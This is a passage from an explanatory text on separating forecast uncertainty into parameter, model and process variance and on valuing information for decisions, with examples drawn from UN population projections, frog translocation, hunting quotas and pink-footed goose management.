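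All these errors are measured against estimates that may be wrong. In countries without a census in the 1990s, the projections looked less biased than elsewhere, perhaps because no new count had forced demographers to revise their estimates. The world total is an even less reliable guide to accuracy, because errors for different countries can cancel. In the World Bank's 1988 forecast, the five-year projection for China was too low by 7.4 people per thousand of world population, and the one for Nigeria was too high by 6.1. These two errors, which came mostly from wrong starting populations, nearly cancelled by luck, and Bulatao warns that future errors may not.

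### From a 30% to an 80% chance of a peak

Over ten years, the United Nations raised its estimated probability that world population will peak this century from about 30% to 80%. Nobody can check either figure against the outcome before 2100, but an analyst can ask whether such a large revision shows that the earlier forecast was overconfident.

Probabilities from one coherent model obey a simple limit. Let q be the chance that a probability now at 30% will at some time reach 80%. Among the futures in which it does, at least 80% must end with a peak, or the figure of 80% would be wrong. These futures alone contribute at least 0.8q to the total probability of a peak, which is 0.30. So

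0.8q ≤ 0.30, and q ≤ 0.30/0.80 = 37.5%

A perfectly calibrated forecaster could see a rise like this in up to three cases out of eight, so the rise does not prove overconfidence.

The limit covers the whole period up to 2100, however, and a rise within ten years should be much rarer. Suppose the peak depends on a single normally distributed quantity, such as average fertility over the century. If ten years of data remove 30% of that quantity's variance, there is about a 1% chance that the probability of a peak is 80% or more after ten years. If they remove half of the variance, the chance is about 6%. The revision would therefore be surprising if the model had not changed. But the peak is one of many published probabilities, and it attracts attention partly because its probability moved so far.

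Between the two estimates, the Population Division added uncertainty about past fertility and about migration to the model, so the limit no longer applies. The United Nations attributes the rise to falling fertility, but that does not show how much the new methods contributed. Running the 2024 method on the data available in 2014 would help to separate the two effects. If it gave about 30%, the new data would explain the rise. If it gave 60%, much of the rise would come from the change of method, and the original 30% would have left out a large part of the model uncertainty.

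## Using the separation to decide what to study and what to report

Once an analyst has divided a projection's variance into parameter, model and process contributions, she knows which parts research could reduce. Whether a reduction is worth paying for depends on how people will use the projection.

### What a longer record buys

The table shows the random-walk projection of the example stock at 50 years for records of different lengths, assuming that the estimated mean growth stays at 0.02 and the yearly standard deviation at 0.10.

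| Yearly growth rates in the record | Parameter variance | Process variance | Total | 80% range (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 500–14,800 |
| 40 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 700–10,600 |
| 80 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 860–8,630 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,100–6,730 |

Doubling the record from 20 to 40 growth rates halves the parameter variance but lowers the total variance by 36%. Doubling it again to 80 takes another 40 years of counts and removes half as much variance as the first doubling.

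Old hunting records could supply 20 more growth rates and improve the projection immediately, provided the herd grew at the same average rate in those years. Otherwise the biologist has to wait 20 years. By then her target date will be only 30 years away, and the total variance for that date will have fallen to 0.525. Much of that improvement comes from having observed 20 of the 50 yearly shocks, which does not help someone who must decide today.

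Dietze points out that extra sampling reduces uncertainty faster for a poorly measured parameter than for a well-measured one that matters only because the outcome is very sensitive to it. Suppose adult survival and clutch size each contribute 0.10 to a projection's variance, and biologists have 40 years of data on survival but only five on clutch size. Five more years of data on each would lower survival's contribution to 0.089 and clutch size's to 0.050.

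### The expected value of perfect information

A smaller variance improves a decision only if it could lead someone to act differently. Decision theorists therefore compare the result of choosing now with the result of learning the truth first and then choosing. With V(a, X) for the value of action a when the unknowns turn out to be X, the expected value of perfect information is

E[max_a V(a, X)] − max_a E[V(a, X)]

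In the first term, the manager picks the best action for each possible truth, and the analyst averages the results. In the second, she picks the one action that is best on average. A version for a single factor X_i, called the expected value of partial perfect information, leaves the other factors uncertain:

E[max_a E(V(a, X) | X_i)] − max_a E[V(a, X)]

In *When do we need more data?*, Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015) work through an example with a threatened frog. Managers can leave a population of 100 frogs alone or move 50 of them to a new site, which has a 50% chance of harbouring a deadly fungus. Moving them leads to a population of 135 in ten years if the site is clean, but only 55 if it is infected. The average is 95, so the managers should leave the frogs alone and expect 100. If they knew whether the site was infected, they would move frogs only if it was clean and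 expect (135 + 100)/2 = 117.5. Perfect information would therefore raise the expected population by 17.5 frogs.

Testing one animal at the new site with an imperfect test, which detects 73% of infections and gives a false alarm in 6% of clean cases, is worth 10.4 frogs. The test's value also depends on the managers' initial estimate of the chance of infection. It is highest when that estimate is about 44%, where the two actions are equally good, rather than at 50%, where the managers are most uncertain. If they already put the chance below 6% or above 74%, a single test is worth nothing, because no result would change their decision.

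### A hunting quota for the example stock

The manager of the example stock must choose a quota of 20 or 50 animals a year for the next ten years. She values an animal taken by hunters as much as one alive in year ten, so she adds the number taken to the number alive then.

She is uncertain about two quantities. Mean log growth without hunting is either −0.002 or 0.042, one standard error below or above the estimate. Each animal shot reduces the herd by one animal or, if many of those shot would have died anyway, by half an animal on average. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives animals taken plus animals left, averaged over the weather.

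| | Slow growth, full loss | Fast growth, full loss | Slow growth, half loss | Fast growth, half loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 20 | 1,028 | 1,551 | 1,129 | 1,675 | 1,346 |
| Quota of 50 | 1,024 | 1,477 | 1,277 | 1,788 | 1,392 |
| Gain from the larger quota | −4 | −74 | +148 | +113 | +46 |

Without more information, she should choose a quota of 50. At that quota, growth accounts for 74% of the variance from the two unknowns, and the loss per animal shot accounts for 25%. A researcher who relied on these shares would study growth.

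But learning the growth rate would not change the decision. The larger quota, 50, is better by 72 animals on average if growth is slow and by about 20 if it is fast, so she would choose it either way and the information is worth nothing. If she learned instead that each animal shot reduces the herd by a full animal, she would switch to the smaller quota and gain 39 animals on average. There is a 50% chance that she would learn this, so finding out is worth 19.5 animals. Learning both facts is also worth 19.5.

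*Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (Chávez and Henrion, 2013) explains that when there are only two actions, the value of information depends on the difference between their outcomes. Fast growth adds about 500 animals under either quota but changes the difference between the two outcomes by only about 50. The loss per animal shot accounts for 90% of the variance of that difference.

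An imperfect study would be worth much less than 19.5 animals. If it identified the true loss per animal 80% of the time, it would be worth about 2.5 animals. If it were right 75% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because she would keep the quota of 50 whatever it found.

The value of learning the growth rate also depends on the manager's objective. If she values an animal taken 20% less than a living one, the gain from the larger quota falls by 60 in every column. The smaller quota is then better on average, but the larger one is better if growth is slow. Learning the growth rate is now worth 6 animals, although the biology is the same.

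### When variance shares mislead and when they do not

A real decision shows the same pattern. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the risk that erosion would expose buried nuclear waste at three possible sites in Switzerland. Uncertainty about how fast the rock is rising contributed clearly to the variance at every site. But one site had the lowest risk whatever the rate, so measuring the rate better would not change which site was best on this criterion.

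In a study of a flood basin on the Danube, uncertainty about indirect damage accounted for 34% of the variance and was worth €215,000 to resolve. Lowering the yearly discount rate from 2% to 1% left the variance share unchanged, but it made the basin so clearly worth building that the value of information fell to practically zero.

The value of information should also leave out process uncertainty that nobody can resolve before the decision. In an illustrative choice between three flood defences, Straub and colleagues put the value of knowing everything, including the highest future load on the defence, at €2.3 million. Knowing everything except that load was worth €0.92 million, which is the most that research could be worth. The hunting quota table averages over the weather for the same reason.

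Variance shares do measure the value of information if the only task is to publish a single figure with the smallest average squared error. The best figure is then the mean, and its average squared error is the variance. Learning a factor's true value reduces that error, on average, by the variance of the mean outcome given the factor. Dividing this reduction by the total variance gives the factor's Sobol' share. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) uses this result to rank parameters for further study.

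A statistical office that publishes a central forecast is roughly in this position, but a planner who builds schools from the forecast may not be. If a shortage of places is worse than a surplus, she should build for more children than the mean forecast. How many more depends on the total spread, including the process variance, which she cannot reduce. A better estimate of the yearly standard deviation can therefore be useful to her even though it barely changes the mean.

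### The pink-footed goose

The pink-footed geese that breed in Svalbard spend the winter in Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium. Their growing numbers have caused conflicts with farmers, and geese can damage the tundra. *Implementation of the first adaptive management plan* describes the international plan that governments adopted for them in 2012. The plan sets a target population size, and managers adjust the hunt each year based on the latest state of the population.

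Johnson, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty, robustness, and the value of information*, studied how much reducing uncertainty about the population could improve management. They combined three models of survival with three of reproduction into nine, which differ in whether crowding and spring temperature affect each rate. The objective was to maximise the harvest over time, with a penalty when the population moved away from a goal of 60,000.

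With equal weights on the nine models, knowing the right one would improve the result by only 3.0%. Knowing the right survival model alone would improve it by 2.2%, and knowing the right reproduction model alone by 0.1%. The remaining 0.7 points come from knowing both. Survival probably matters more because hunting acts on it directly and because it influences population growth more than reproduction does in long-lived birds.

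*Value of information in natural resource management* (Williams and Johnson, 2015) used these results to examine the value of information over a 50-year horizon. The value was lowest for small populations, for which the best harvest is light under every model, and highest for populations near the goal of 60,000, where the choice of harvest is least clear.

They also calculated the value of settling whether each single model is the right one, for a population of 10,000 young and 60,000 adults. The value was highest for M2, the model in which crowding and spring temperature affect both survival and reproduction. But the values did not vary greatly among the nine models, so they advise against concentrating research on any one of them. This is consistent with the result for survival, because a study of survival would distinguish three groups of three models, whereas a test of M2 would separate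 only one model from the other eight.

The 3.0% gain from perfect knowledge is probably slightly too high because it is measured against a strategy that updates the model weights as data arrive but never chooses a harvest in order to learn from it. A strategy that chose some harvests for that purpose would usually perform a little better, leaving less to gain from perfect knowledge.

### Why more data often seem to be worth little

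Small gains are common in such studies. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) describes a 2009 analysis of North Sea herring by Mäntyniemi and colleagues, who considered two models of how the number of young fish depends on the number of parents. In one, the number levels off as parents increase, and in the other it peaks and then declines. Knowing which is right would raise the expected value of the fishery by only 1.6%, but that is 240 million Norwegian crowns, which would pay for a great deal of research.

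Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues write in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* that results like these often contradict the intuition of ecologists and managers, who usually believe new information is critical. One explanation is that several models can recommend similar actions, as the goose models do for small populations.

Williams and Johnson warn against concluding that uncertainty does not matter or that managers can stop monitoring. The 3.0% is the gain from knowing more than the managers already do, and it assumes that they keep counting the geese every year, because the best harvest depends on the count.

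The calculation also covers only the uncertainty that the analyst includes. For example, none of the nine goose models includes a new disease. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* recommends giving uncertain parameters deliberately wide distributions, so that a low value is a safe reason to rule out further research. A low value is also a weak reason to rule it out if all the models share a doubtful assumption.

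Monitoring can also have purposes other than choosing the next action. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever. What is it for?* (2026) reports on a 2025 paper in which Kate Helmstedt and colleagues list fifteen, including detecting unexpected threats, attracting funds and catching rule-breakers. They argue that a programme may not be worth its cost if nobody can explain how its data would affect a decision, but several of these purposes affect decisions only indirectly.

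### What a published separation should state

A reader who wants to use someone else's shares, whether to plan research or to compare populations, needs to know how the analyst obtained them. A published separation should state:

- The quantity whose variance it divides, and whether this is a value for one period, a total over many periods or an average over sites.
- The scale, such as the log of the stock or the number of animals.
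- The horizon and the length of the record.
- The sources it includes and those it leaves out, and whether errors in the equations count as model or process uncertainty.
- The models and their weights, with each model's own variance alongside the combined figure.
- The rule for allocating the variance, with the order of the sources or the values at which the analyst held them fixed.
- The size of the interactions and the source to which the rule assigns them.
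- The total variance as well as the shares.

A short statement for the two-model example could read: "We divided the variance of the log stock in year 50, which is 1.06. Process uncertainty contributes 25%, parameter uncertainty 60% and the choice of model 15%. The models are a random walk (variance 1.75) and a model that returns to a fixed level (variance 0.04). We gave them equal weights and estimated their parameters from 20 years of data, treating the starting count, the size of the shocks and the speed of return as known. We applied the law of total variance with models outermost and process innermost, so interactions count towards the inner source. On the log scale, parameters and shocks do not interact within either model."

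If the analyst also publishes the simulated outcomes, labelled by model and parameter draw, readers can recalculate the shares in numbers of animals, with different model weights or in a different order.
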